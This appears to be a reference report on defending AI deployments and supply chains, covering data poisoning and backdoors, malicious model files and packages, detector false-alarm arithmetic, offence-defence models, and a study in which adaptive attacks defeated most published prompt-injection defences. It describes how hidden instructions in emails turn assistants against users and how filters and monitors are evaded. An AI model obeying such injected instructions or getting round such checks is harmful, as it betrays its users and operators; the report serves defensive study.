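# Can defensive monitoring keep pace with attacks on AI deployments and supply chains?

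## What has to be defended, and what keeping pace means

Defensive monitoring is the practice of watching a computer system's inputs, outputs, files, accounts and network traffic for signs of attack, and acting on them. In artificial intelligence (AI), it covers both deployments and supply chains. An AI deployment is a model in use, with the servers, tools, credentials and data connected to it. An AI supply chain is the training data, model files, software packages, build systems and hardware that go into a deployment. Attackers target both, and they change their methods once they know which defences they face. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. Keeping pace therefore depends on the defenders' speed as much as their skill.

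People disagree about what the AI supply chain includes. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Brackett (2026) counts raw materials and manufacturing capacity along with data and models. She warns that a broad definition spreads effort too thin and a narrow one misses risks. This report uses a fairly narrow definition that covers tampering but not shortages or export controls.

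### One assistant, from training data to running service

A company might give its staff an AI assistant that answers questions from internal documents, reads incoming email and opens support tickets. To build it, the company downloads a model that someone else trained, fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on its own records, and connects it to its mail and ticket systems. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-signed by agencies of seven other countries, goes through this kind of supply chain component by component.

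In data poisoning, an attacker places material in the training data to make the trained model misbehave. One aim is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in a document. Developers can filter the data, quarantine outside data for testing, or train several models on different subsets and look for one that behaves unlike the rest. Poison is hard to find in such large datasets, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre judges that prevention is often more effective than detection here. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can show that the company's copy matches what the publisher released, but not whether the publisher's version was clean.

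The model file probably came from a public model repository such as Hugging Face. That site alone hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary by Melina Beykou for the London defence institute RUSI. Many model files use pickle, a Python format for saving data that can also run code when a program loads the file. The security company Trail of Bits warns in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people who download models from public sources have little or no protection against malicious files. Some scanners look for such files, and Hugging Face displays the results of one from the firm JFrog. But Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges that code inside a model's weights (its learned numbers) is not always malicious, so a scanner that flagged all code would raise false alarms.

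File formats that hold no executable code prevent attackers from hiding malicious code in a model file. They don't prevent a backdoor from being trained into the weights, which adds no foreign code to find. To detect such a backdoor, the company has to test how the model behaves, and an ordinary test reveals it only if the test happens to include the trigger.

Conventional software surrounds the model. Developers install most of it from package registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), which are public stores of software components. PyPI holds nearly 640,000 packages (*CHASE*, 2026), and anyone can upload one. Attackers publish packages whose names resemble popular ones, take over abandoned packages, or add malicious code to a sound package in an update. To defend against this, the company can use package scanners run by the registry, outside researchers or its own staff.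 It can also keep an inventory of its components, so that it can quickly check whether it has installed a package that someone reports as bad.

The build system fetches those packages, assembles the program and ships it. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which came out of a British workshop, lists build systems among the "grey zones" where responsibility is unclear, because updates often start automatically and different teams or vendors may maintain different stages. An intruder in the build system can alter the finished program without changing its source code. The company can look for signs of this in build logs and in a provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how the software was built. Sometimes it can also rebuild the program from the same parts and compare checksums. Hardware problems are mostly familiar, and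 the usual defences are signed drivers and firmware, verified start-up and logging.

Attackers can reach the running service directly. A user may try a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. Someone without an account can try prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads to turn it against its user or operator. For this assistant, that material could be an incoming email. Input filters check incoming text, and output filters check outgoing text for leaks. Account logs record what the assistant did with its credentials, and network logs record where data went. Each covers only part of the activity. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant send a document to a stranger, the account log shows an authorised account doing something it has permission to do. The evidence of an attack is in the text of the email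 or the destination of the traffic.

The company can inspect little of this chain. Plexal and the Oxford centre report that 78% of their workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, but only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey, so this is weak evidence. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, mapped AI's data components to established security practice and found that access controls, encryption and continuous monitoring could address many of the risks, with two clear exceptions, poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks. Those attacks can enter early, at a supplier the buyer has no contact with, so they are also difficult for the buyer to monitor.

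### Three jobs and how to measure them

"Defence" covers preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks, and a defender can be good at one and poor at another. The company prevents an attack if, for example, a hidden instruction tells the assistant to send mail outside the company but the assistant doesn't have permission to do so. It detects an attack when someone notices it, during or afterwards. It recovers when it has stopped the attack, removed what the attacker left and restored a sound service. Recovery is much harder at some points in the supply chain than at others. Once the company knows about a bad package, it can delete it and issue new credentials. A poisoned model is harder to fix. Pruning or further fine-tuning may disrupt what an attacker planted, but will often make the model perform somewhat worse. If neither works, the company needs another model. Monitoring is mainly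 a means of detection, but an alarm about stolen credentials is little use if nobody can revoke them before the thief has finished.

Controlled tests of deployed models usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or targets on which an attack succeeds. If one attempt in twenty works and attempts are independent, an attacker with fifty tries at the same target succeeds at least once about 92% of the time, so one study could report 5% and another 92% for the same defence. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons fail because of differences like this one. Studies also differ in the harmful requests they start from and in the judge, human or software, that decides what counts as success. The paper proposes checking first whether two rates estimate quantities that can sensibly be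 compared, and then whether each test measures its quantity accurately.

Detectors are usually measured by their detection rate, the share of real attacks that they flag. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) pairs the false-negative rate, the share of real attacks that a detector misses, with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags as attacks. Neither rate depends on the base rate, the share of all examined items that are attacks.

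Two more measures concern time. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and detection. It can last years, as with one package that stole cloud credentials and was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. Response lag is the time between the first use of a new attack method and the point when a working defense is in use. A company that detects and removes an intruder within an hour has a short dwell time, but the response lag continues until there is a working defense against the method the intruder used.

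A high detection rate in a test leaves most of this out. The test set contains attacks that somebody has already collected, but according to the Australian guidance, attackers often change their evasion techniques in response to new controls. The rate also doesn't measure when the alarm comes, whether anyone acts on it, or how often the detector flags harmless items, which in practice determines whether anyone can use it.

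### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a registry receives 1,000,000 uploads, 10 of them malicious. Its scanner catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives about 10 true alarms among about 1,000 false ones, so roughly 1% of alarms are real. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

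When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, raises that share to about 9%, and another tenfold cut raises it to about half.

Axelsson made this argument for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if a detector missed nothing, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were real. No experiments in computer security had tested how many false alarms operators would tolerate, so he used studies of plant control rooms. These suggested to him that most operators would have lost all faith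 in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Erbacher found that the problem persisted in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022).

For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two PyPI maintainers and an academic researcher. At the time, PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week, and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages a week. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. At one minute per report, the real malware alone would take all of that time, and the thousand false alarms in the worked example would take nearly 17 hours. The maintainers wanted a false-positive rate of at most 0.001%, but the scanners that Vu and colleagues tested flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages.

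Newer scanners do far better, and real registries contain more malware than the worked example assumes. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, with its threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate. Each day, it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms. In the *MalGuard* (2025) trial, the tool flagged 144 of 64,348 uploads, and reviewers confirmed 113 of those as malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were harmless test demos that used suspicious-looking functions and six were pranks.

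| Setting | Base rate | False-positive rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Axelsson's installation | 1 in 50,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Montaruli and colleagues | about 1 in 1,000 | about 0.09% | 53% |
| *MalGuard* | about 1 in 570 | about 0.05% | 78% |

The base rates in the two trials count only the malware that the scanners found, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. Still, the jump from 1% to 53% comes almost entirely from the difference in base rates, since the false-positive rates are nearly equal. Mass-produced malware is common enough for a scanner to be useful. But a backdoor planted in one model to reach one company is rare, so a scanner looking for it works under the conditions in the table's top rows, or possibly worse ones. PyPI's maintainers had come to a similar view from experience. They wanted automatic checks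 to filter out frequent, low-effort attacks, and believed that a sophisticated attacker could always evade them.

### A simple picture of pace

The following arithmetic is this reference's own illustration. Suppose a new attack method arrives every *T* days and each takes *L* days to answer (the response lag). If *L* is shorter than *T*, the defender faces an unanswered method for a fraction *L*/*T* of the time. If *L* is longer than *T*, there is always at least one.

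Let *T* be 90 days. If *L* is 30 days, the defender lacks an answer for a third of the time. If *L* is 120 days, each new method arrives 30 days before the answer to the previous one is ready, so the defender always faces at least one unanswered method, and faces two for 30 days in every 90. This assumes that the defender can work on several answers in parallel. A team that handles one at a time answers about three methods a year while four arrive, so its backlog keeps growing.

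The picture is simplified, since real attacks don't come at regular intervals and an open method does harm only if somebody uses it, but it still helps show where *L* comes from. *L* runs from the first use of a new method until defenders have noticed it, devised an answer and got that answer installed, so it includes all the time before anyone notices. Better filters do not shorten *L* if customers take months to install them.

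Detection methods also differ in how far they lag behind new attacks. Axelsson distinguished signature detection, which looks for known patterns of attack, from anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual. A signature scanner can't detect most new methods until it is updated. An anomaly detector may catch a new method on its first day, though an attacker can sometimes train it beforehand to treat bad behaviour as normal. It also flags a good deal of harmless but unusual activity, so faster detection is likely to bring more false alarms.

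## Models and expert arguments about which side gains

Whether defenders can shorten their response lag depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker gains from extra effort compared with what a defender gains from the same effort. The term comes from military studies, where writers often gave the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that a fixed ratio implies $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. They found cases where, as both sides spend more, the balance shifts first towards attackers and then towards defenders.

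### When both sides put in more effort

Their cyber model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of having escaped the defender. Until one side has found everything, the attacker can therefore expect to hold

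usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If a system has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search equally hard and find 2 each, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds 5, the attacker has 2.5. At 8 each the average falls back to 1.6, and at 10 it is zero. Early on, the two sides have mostly found different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. Later, the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border: a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much as half a wall, because an attacker can walk around half a wall.

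They give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A full defence at any one point must stop nearly every attack there. The defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. The attacker must be able to find a poorly covered point at some lower level of investment. The attack as a whole must succeed to some degree if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at every point.

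Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. A ship has to shoot at each missile separately because it can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If an attacker fires 10 missiles and the ship fires two interceptors at each, with each interceptor having a 70% chance of hitting, then on average 9% of the missiles, or 0.9, get through. If both sides double their numbers, an average of 1.8 get through, and each further doubling by both sides doubles that average again.

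AI systems have both kinds of problem. The software around a model has a finite number of flaws, and each fix removes one permanently. An input filter is more like the ship's interceptors, because attackers can word a malicious request in endless ways and defenders can't rule out every version. If the filter misses a fixed share of attempts, doubling the attempts doubles the successes. Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result for defenders therefore applies much better to patching than to filtering.

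Even for patching, the model leaves out the delay that matters most here, between the defender finding a flaw and customers installing the fix, because it counts a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. If customers have installed only 80% of the fixes when the attacker strikes, the attacker still has 2 usable flaws out of 10 when both sides have found everything. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest, whereas each software update can add some. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than developers introduce them.

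The strongest case against Garfinkel and Dafoe's conclusion comes from Eric Rescorla, whose work they discuss. He argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so defenders' searches remove few of the flaws attackers would use. The best data available in 2019 supported him, though not conclusively. Garfinkel and Dafoe reply that their model predicts such rare rediscovery when both sides have found only a small share of the flaws. They add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. They hadn't tested whether the pattern holds over several rounds of attack and response.

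All this assumes that defenders invest, but Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many companies may not. If there are 10 flaws and the defender never finds more than 2, an attacker who improves from finding 2 to finding all 10 goes from an average of 1.6 usable flaws to 8.

### A ratio for the arms race

The attacker in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model searches for flaws without looking at what the defender has built. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker who studies the defence and invests in beating it. Bono's model starts with a single point of entry and the probability *q* that an attacker gets through it.

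| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a*, *d* | how intensively the attacker and the defender use AI |
| *q*₀ | probability of a breach when neither uses AI |
| *h*(*a*) | how much AI strengthens the attack; starts at 1 and rises ever more slowly |
| δ(*a*) | how well each unit of defensive AI works; starts at δ₀ and falls as the attacker adapts |
| *s* | how broad a range of warning signals the defender can use |
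| α | the slope of *h* at the start, that is, what the attacker's first bit of AI adds |

The probability of a breach is

*q* = *q*₀*h*(*a*) / [*q*₀*h*(*a*) + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ(*a*)*ds*)]

This is easier to read as odds. The attacker's AI multiplies the odds of a breach by *h*(*a*), and the defender's AI divides them by 1 + δ(*a*)*ds*. Bono then asks which side changes *q* more by adding a little more AI. He defines

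*R* = (∂*q*/∂*a*) / (−∂*q*/∂*d*)

The numerator is how fast *q* rises as the attacker adds AI, and the denominator is how fast it falls as the defender does. If *R* is below 1, a unit of defensive AI has the larger effect. If it is above 1, a unit of attacking AI does. When neither side has invested yet, *R* comes to α/(δ₀*s*). Once both have, it becomes

*R* = *h*′(*a*)(1 + δ(*a*)*ds*) / (*h*(*a*)δ(*a*)*s*) + |δ′(*a*)|*d* / δ(*a*)

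where *h*′ and δ′ are the slopes of *h* and δ. The first term is amplification, the attacker's gain from stronger attacks. The second is erosion, the gain from making existing defences work less well. Erosion is zero when *d* is zero, since there is nothing to erode, and it grows with *d*. Heavy investment by the defender therefore makes it more worthwhile for the attacker to learn how to get around that investment.

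As an example with invented numbers, suppose *q*₀ = 20%, δ₀ = 1, *h*(*a*) = √(1 + *a*) (so α = 0.5), and δ(*a*) = 1/(1 + 0.5*a*).

| Situation | *a* | *d* | *s* | *R* | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI yet, broad signals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 20.0% |
| No AI yet, a quarter of the signals | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 20.0% |
| Both sides have invested | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 21.7% |
| The defender invests more | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.29 | 18.5% |

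In the first row, an extra 0.01 of attacking AI raises the probability of a breach by about 0.08 percentage points, and an extra 0.01 of defensive AI lowers it by about 0.16. For a defender with a quarter of the signals, the same step lowers it by 0.04, which puts *R* at 2. In the last two rows, defensive AI increases from 2 to 3 and *R* rises above 1, yet breaches become less likely. This can happen because *R* compares the effect of the next step on each side and doesn't measure overall safety.

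It doesn't measure value for money either, because Bono's *a* and *d* are intensities of use, not sums of money. If a unit of defensive AI cost four times as much as a unit of attacking AI, the defender in the first row would get half as much per dollar as the attacker, despite an *R* of 0.5.

Most organisations have many points of entry, and Bono's main result concerns them. Let *N* now be the number of entry points. Let ρ, between 0 and 1, be how thinly the defender's capacity to process signals spreads as entry points multiply. Let γ, also between 0 and 1, be how much a signal at one entry point helps detection at the others. At the start,

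*R*₀ = α*N*^ρ / (δ₀*s*[1 + γ(*N* − 1)])

The first row of the table can be recalculated for ten entry points and a fixed team of analysts who must divide their attention among them (ρ = 1). If they treat each entry point separately (γ = 0), *R*₀ is 5. If every signal helps at every entry point (γ = 1), *R*₀ is 0.5, the same as for a single entry point. It falls below 1 once γ passes about 0.44. For the company with the AI assistant, raising γ would mean connecting a strange email, an unusual document request and an odd network destination, which might not cause alarm individually.

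Much of this result comes from the assumption about dilution. If monitoring is automated well enough to cover each new entry point at full strength (ρ = 0), *R*₀ is 0.5 for ten entry points even with no connection between signals. Bono also takes γ as given, without counting what the defender must spend to achieve it, and the model leaves out false alarms, though combining ten streams of alerts could produce many. The total risk still grows with the number of entry points, whatever γ is. If each has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of ten fails is about 18%.

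Two other assumptions matter for the question of pace. Bono shows that the arms race settles at a single steady level, but only by assuming that no defence loses its effectiveness very quickly as attackers adapt. A filter that fails completely once someone publishes a way around it might well violate that assumption. He also assumes that both sides adjust to each other at the same speed, so the model can't show what happens when one side is slower.

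Bono acknowledges that in a supply-chain attack, customers automatically receive the bad component from the compromised supplier, and connecting signals across their own systems can't prevent that. Connecting signals can only help them notice what the attacker does next. If the component is a model with a backdoor, there may be no signals to connect until the trigger appears.

### One success against many steps

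*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine common arguments for an attacker's advantage, including that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. Its nine arguments for the defender include the standard reply that an intrusion takes many steps and a mistake at any of them can reveal it.

Detectors that are individually poor can together give a lot of protection. If an intrusion takes 10 steps and the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each, independently of the others, the chance of missing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The defender therefore has about a 65% chance of noticing the intruder at some point.

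The saying and the reply are both right, because the saying is about whole campaigns and the reply is about the steps within one. An attacker who can run three independent campaigns against this defender has about a 72% chance of getting at least one through unnoticed. But a failed campaign can reveal the attacker's methods and servers. If the first campaign puts the defender on alert and doubles the chance of noticing each step to 20%, a second has only about an 11% chance of passing unnoticed.

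The 65% figure depends heavily on the detectors being independent. If all ten share a blind spot, for instance because they rely on the same AI model, an attacker who gets past one gets past all of them, and the chance of detection stays at 10%. In a less extreme case, half of all attackers know how to avoid the monitoring completely, and the defender has a 20% chance of detecting each step taken by the rest. The average is still 10% per step, but the defender detects only about 45% of intrusions. Dependence can also raise the chance of detection. Ten detectors that each catch a different tenth of intruders, with no overlap, would together catch all of them. An average of 10% per step is therefore compatible with an overall detection rate anywhere from 10% to 100%.

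Detectors that miss the same attacks weaken the defender. This kind of dependence differs from the correlation in Bono's model, which strengthens the defender because analysts can combine the signals. A company that buys all its monitoring from one vendor may get both effects.

More steps also mean more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless activity, ten independent detectors wrongly flag about 1% of harmless ten-step sequences. False alarms rise tenfold while detections rise only six and a half times, so a smaller share of alarms is real. A defender can reduce false alarms by waiting for two or more signs before raising the alarm, but will then detect fewer intrusions, and detect them later.

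Some attacks have far fewer than ten steps. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read other people's private data from servers they could already reach. Prompt injection can be almost as short. An email arrives and the assistant sends a document out. Giving an assistant broad permissions removes many of the steps an intruder would otherwise have to take. If an attack has two independent steps and defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each one, their chance of noticing the attack is 19%.

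### Delay and friction

Detecting an intruder helps only if the defender still has time to act. In *Defense in Depth* (2019), Lohn distinguished two ways of layering defences. In a blockade, the defender builds so many layers that no attacker gets through them all. In a delay strategy, any layer may fail, but together the layers slow attackers until the defender can find and remove them. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, holds that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do by imposing delay and friction, but calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

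To see the effect of delay in the ten-step example, suppose the defender needs some time after an alarm to remove the intruder, and must do so before the tenth step is complete.

| Attacker's time per step | Time to remove the intruder | Forced wait before the last step | Latest useful alarm | Chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 days | none | step 7 | 52% |
| half a day | 3 days | none | step 4 | 34% |
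| half a day | 1.5 days | none | step 7 | 52% |
| half a day | 3 days | 2 days | step 8 | 57% |
| 1 hour | 3 days | none | none | 0% |

The detectors are equally good in every row. When the attacker works twice as fast, the defender's chance drops from 52% to 34%, and it recovers if the defender also works twice as fast. Forcing the attacker to wait helps slightly more than doubling the defender's speed, even if the defender responds no faster. Lohn's examples of such friction include lockouts after wrong passwords and human approval for large file transfers. Defenders can impose these because they control the system, and an attacker's AI can't use more computation to shorten a compulsory two-day wait.

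There are good arguments against relying on this. Friction slows down everyone, including staff, and a company under commercial pressure may remove it. Defenders also need approval for drastic steps such as wiping a computer, and they have to check that a fix works before they push it out. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded flights. Letting an AI agent respond at full speed would remove some of the delay, but an attacker who deceived the agent could get it to shut down the company's own systems.

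Lohn has become more worried. In *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), an op-ed prompted by an attack in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude model, he argued that layered defence may break down against attackers who adapt and operate at large scale. This follows from the arithmetic above, since an AI attacker that can cheaply run many campaigns and learn from each gets more attempts and may also find blind spots that the layers share. But his earlier modelling in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) scaled up the number of defences as well as attacks, and he offered it as a guide to intuition rather than a final answer.

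Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, are more skeptical of monitoring. They are economists in the US Federal Reserve system, and the paper is preliminary and written under their own names. In their model, attackers and defenders both improve over time. Defenders have to keep improving detection as attackers get better, while prevention keeps working. For instance, a ban on an AI assistant sending external email holds however clever prompt injections become. They also prove that detection can't substitute for prevention at all when the harm is irreversible.

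The proof assumes, however, that review can't happen in time to stop the irreversible action. A compulsory wait before a large transfer is designed to allow time for that review. The result is therefore strongest for actions that an AI agent completes instantly, and it gives companies a reason to add a wait before any such actions they can't do without. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper doesn't claim to have fitted the model to real deployments.

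### Detection against deception

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, is more optimistic about detection. He argues that attackers have to deceive, since they must enter a system and manipulate it unnoticed, while defenders have to detect. In his view, today's AI models favour defenders because they are good at recognising patterns and poor at producing original, cunning behaviour. He expects this advantage to grow with the stakes, because large organisations have more data for their detectors and the best attackers depend most on originality.

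He checks the theory against three recent cases. In mid-2025 the AI system XBOW topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a site where people report security flaws, with nearly 1,000 reports, but a researcher who reviewed them found that many were basic. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets. Only a small number succeeded, and the group relied mostly on known open-source tools that well-equipped defenders can detect. In a case reported in February 2026, a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexico's government. The group needed over 1,000 prompts, and human hackers had taken more than 15 times as much data a month earlier.

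These cases fit the theory but are a weak test of it. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a human team would have breached, so the low success rate doesn't show that AI made the attackers less effective. A few successes may also be enough for an attacker who doesn't mind which targets they breach. Gigabytes are a poor measure of damage. Maschmeyer also suggests that better defences could explain the absence of major AI-powered attacks, so it is difficult to see what evidence would count against his argument.

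In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers agrees that AI has helped defenders so far but warns that more autonomous frontier models could shift the advantage sharply to attackers. The disagreement is mostly about whether the weaknesses of current models will last. Maschmeyer thinks they are intrinsic to large language models, but accepts that a different kind of AI could overturn his conclusion. That first claim is the part of his argument most open to doubt, because AI models have quickly become better at attacks in tests.

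Even if AI never learned to deceive well, human attackers could still deceive AI detectors. Lohn points out that attackers can make AI models detect things that aren't there and miss things that are, and that more complex models have historically offered more ways to do this. Maschmeyer makes a good case that defensive AI works well before attackers adapt to it (in Bono's terms, that δ₀ is high), but he has much less evidence about how far δ falls afterwards. His argument is most convincing for large, well-run organisations facing known tools.

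### Who gets the defences

Maschmeyer doesn't expect small organisations to share in the defender's advantage. He thinks they will suffer most from AI-assisted attacks because they can't afford advanced AI defences. Murphy and Stone similarly argue that organisations with few resources will face stronger attackers without comparable AI defences. Bono reasons that an attacker who picks targets by expected payoff will turn away from an organisation that improves its defences and towards others. Spending by large companies may therefore send more attackers to small ones.

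Lohn gives the best argument on the other side. Small organisations mostly lack expertise, which AI could make cheap. Much of the work of securing a system is tedious rather than difficult. One American set of guidelines, for example, runs to almost 500 pages. If expert-level AI became widely available, a small company could secure itself as well as a large one does today, and might even be a harder target because it has fewer systems to attack.

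For this to happen, though, small organisations would have to adopt the tools, and somebody would have to install the fixes. Lohn notes that installing a patch has often taken much longer than writing it. Maschmeyer makes faster patching a condition of his forecast, and accepts that attackers with AI will face defenders without it while adoption remains uneven. Murphy and Stone are concerned with what small organisations will actually do, rather than the protection Lohn argues they could have. Their view seems the safer assumption for the next few years, unless suppliers build the protection into products that small organisations already use.

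The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding software flaws can also help attackers find and exploit them, and that defensive AI may shift the balance in unpredictable ways. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such a tool increases the number of flaws that both the attacker and the defender find. If there are 10 flaws, raising the number each side finds from 2 to 5 helps the attacker, while raising it from 5 to 8 helps the defender. Whether to release the tool widely therefore depends on how many flaws remain, and no one knows that number for any large system.

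None of this work measures the actual balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't plot any real system on their curve, and Bono doesn't estimate α, δ₀ or γ for any organisation. Maschmeyer offers some evidence for the theory, but it comes from selected incidents. Lohn collected arguments without trying to weigh them, and he doubts that a single balance exists, since people use the term for cost, damage, the difficulty of an attack and the likelihood of conflict. Published estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by a factor of a million, even though cost seems the easiest of these to measure.

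## Controlled tests of filters and monitors on deployed models

Bono's model has a term for how much of its effect a defence loses as attackers adapt, but no measurements of that loss. Researchers can measure part of it directly by putting a defence around a model and having people or other models try to beat it.

### How a filter decides

A filter around a model is usually a classifier, a second, smaller model that reads text and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The system blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and answer together, which helps when a user has got the model to answer in code words that look harmless without the prompt.

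Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more honest requests. Suppose a filter catches 80% of attacks and refuses one in 10,000 honest requests at a high threshold, and catches 95% and refuses one in 200 at a lower one. For a service with a million honest requests a day, the lower threshold means 5,000 wrongful refusals a day instead of 100.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

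In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Those evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or general attack programs not adjusted to the defence. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and the paper later appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

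The defences work in four ways:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the untrusted outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds protective wording that a program has optimised.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor put a separate detector around the model.
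- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign that the text has taken control. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, they probably came from the incoming text.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work against each defence. In one attack, a model made five tries per session over 32 sessions and learned from its scores. In another, a language model kept rewriting its most promising attempts, with a limit of 800 queries. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They used a fourth attack, which needs access to the model's internals, only on RPO.

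The learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing each defence, and the rewriting attacker saw the detectors' confidence scores. Human competitors weren't told whether a defence was in place, but could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, rather than how hard it was to break.

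The adaptive attack succeeded on over 95% of targets protected by Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. MELON did slightly better against an attacker who didn't know how it worked, who succeeded 76% of the time, but an attacker who did know succeeded 95% of the time.

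Eight of the defences were tested against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The table shows seven of them, each added to the same two models.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
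|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

Tested only against the fixed attack, MELON and PIGuard would have looked perfect. Against the adaptive attack, PIGuard did best on Gemini but cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of defence, since GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted almost as well as Gemini with PIGuard.

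These rates count a target as compromised if any of up to 800 tries worked. The competition also measured success per submission, and the same defences can look far stronger by that measure. In one MELON challenge, the success rate against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% without the defence to 0.4% with it. But an attacker with a 0.4% chance per try needs only about 250 tries on average, which a program can easily make. The per-submission figures are also noisy. In a PromptGuard challenge, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the detector was added, probably because different people made the attempts or the participants had learned in the meantime.

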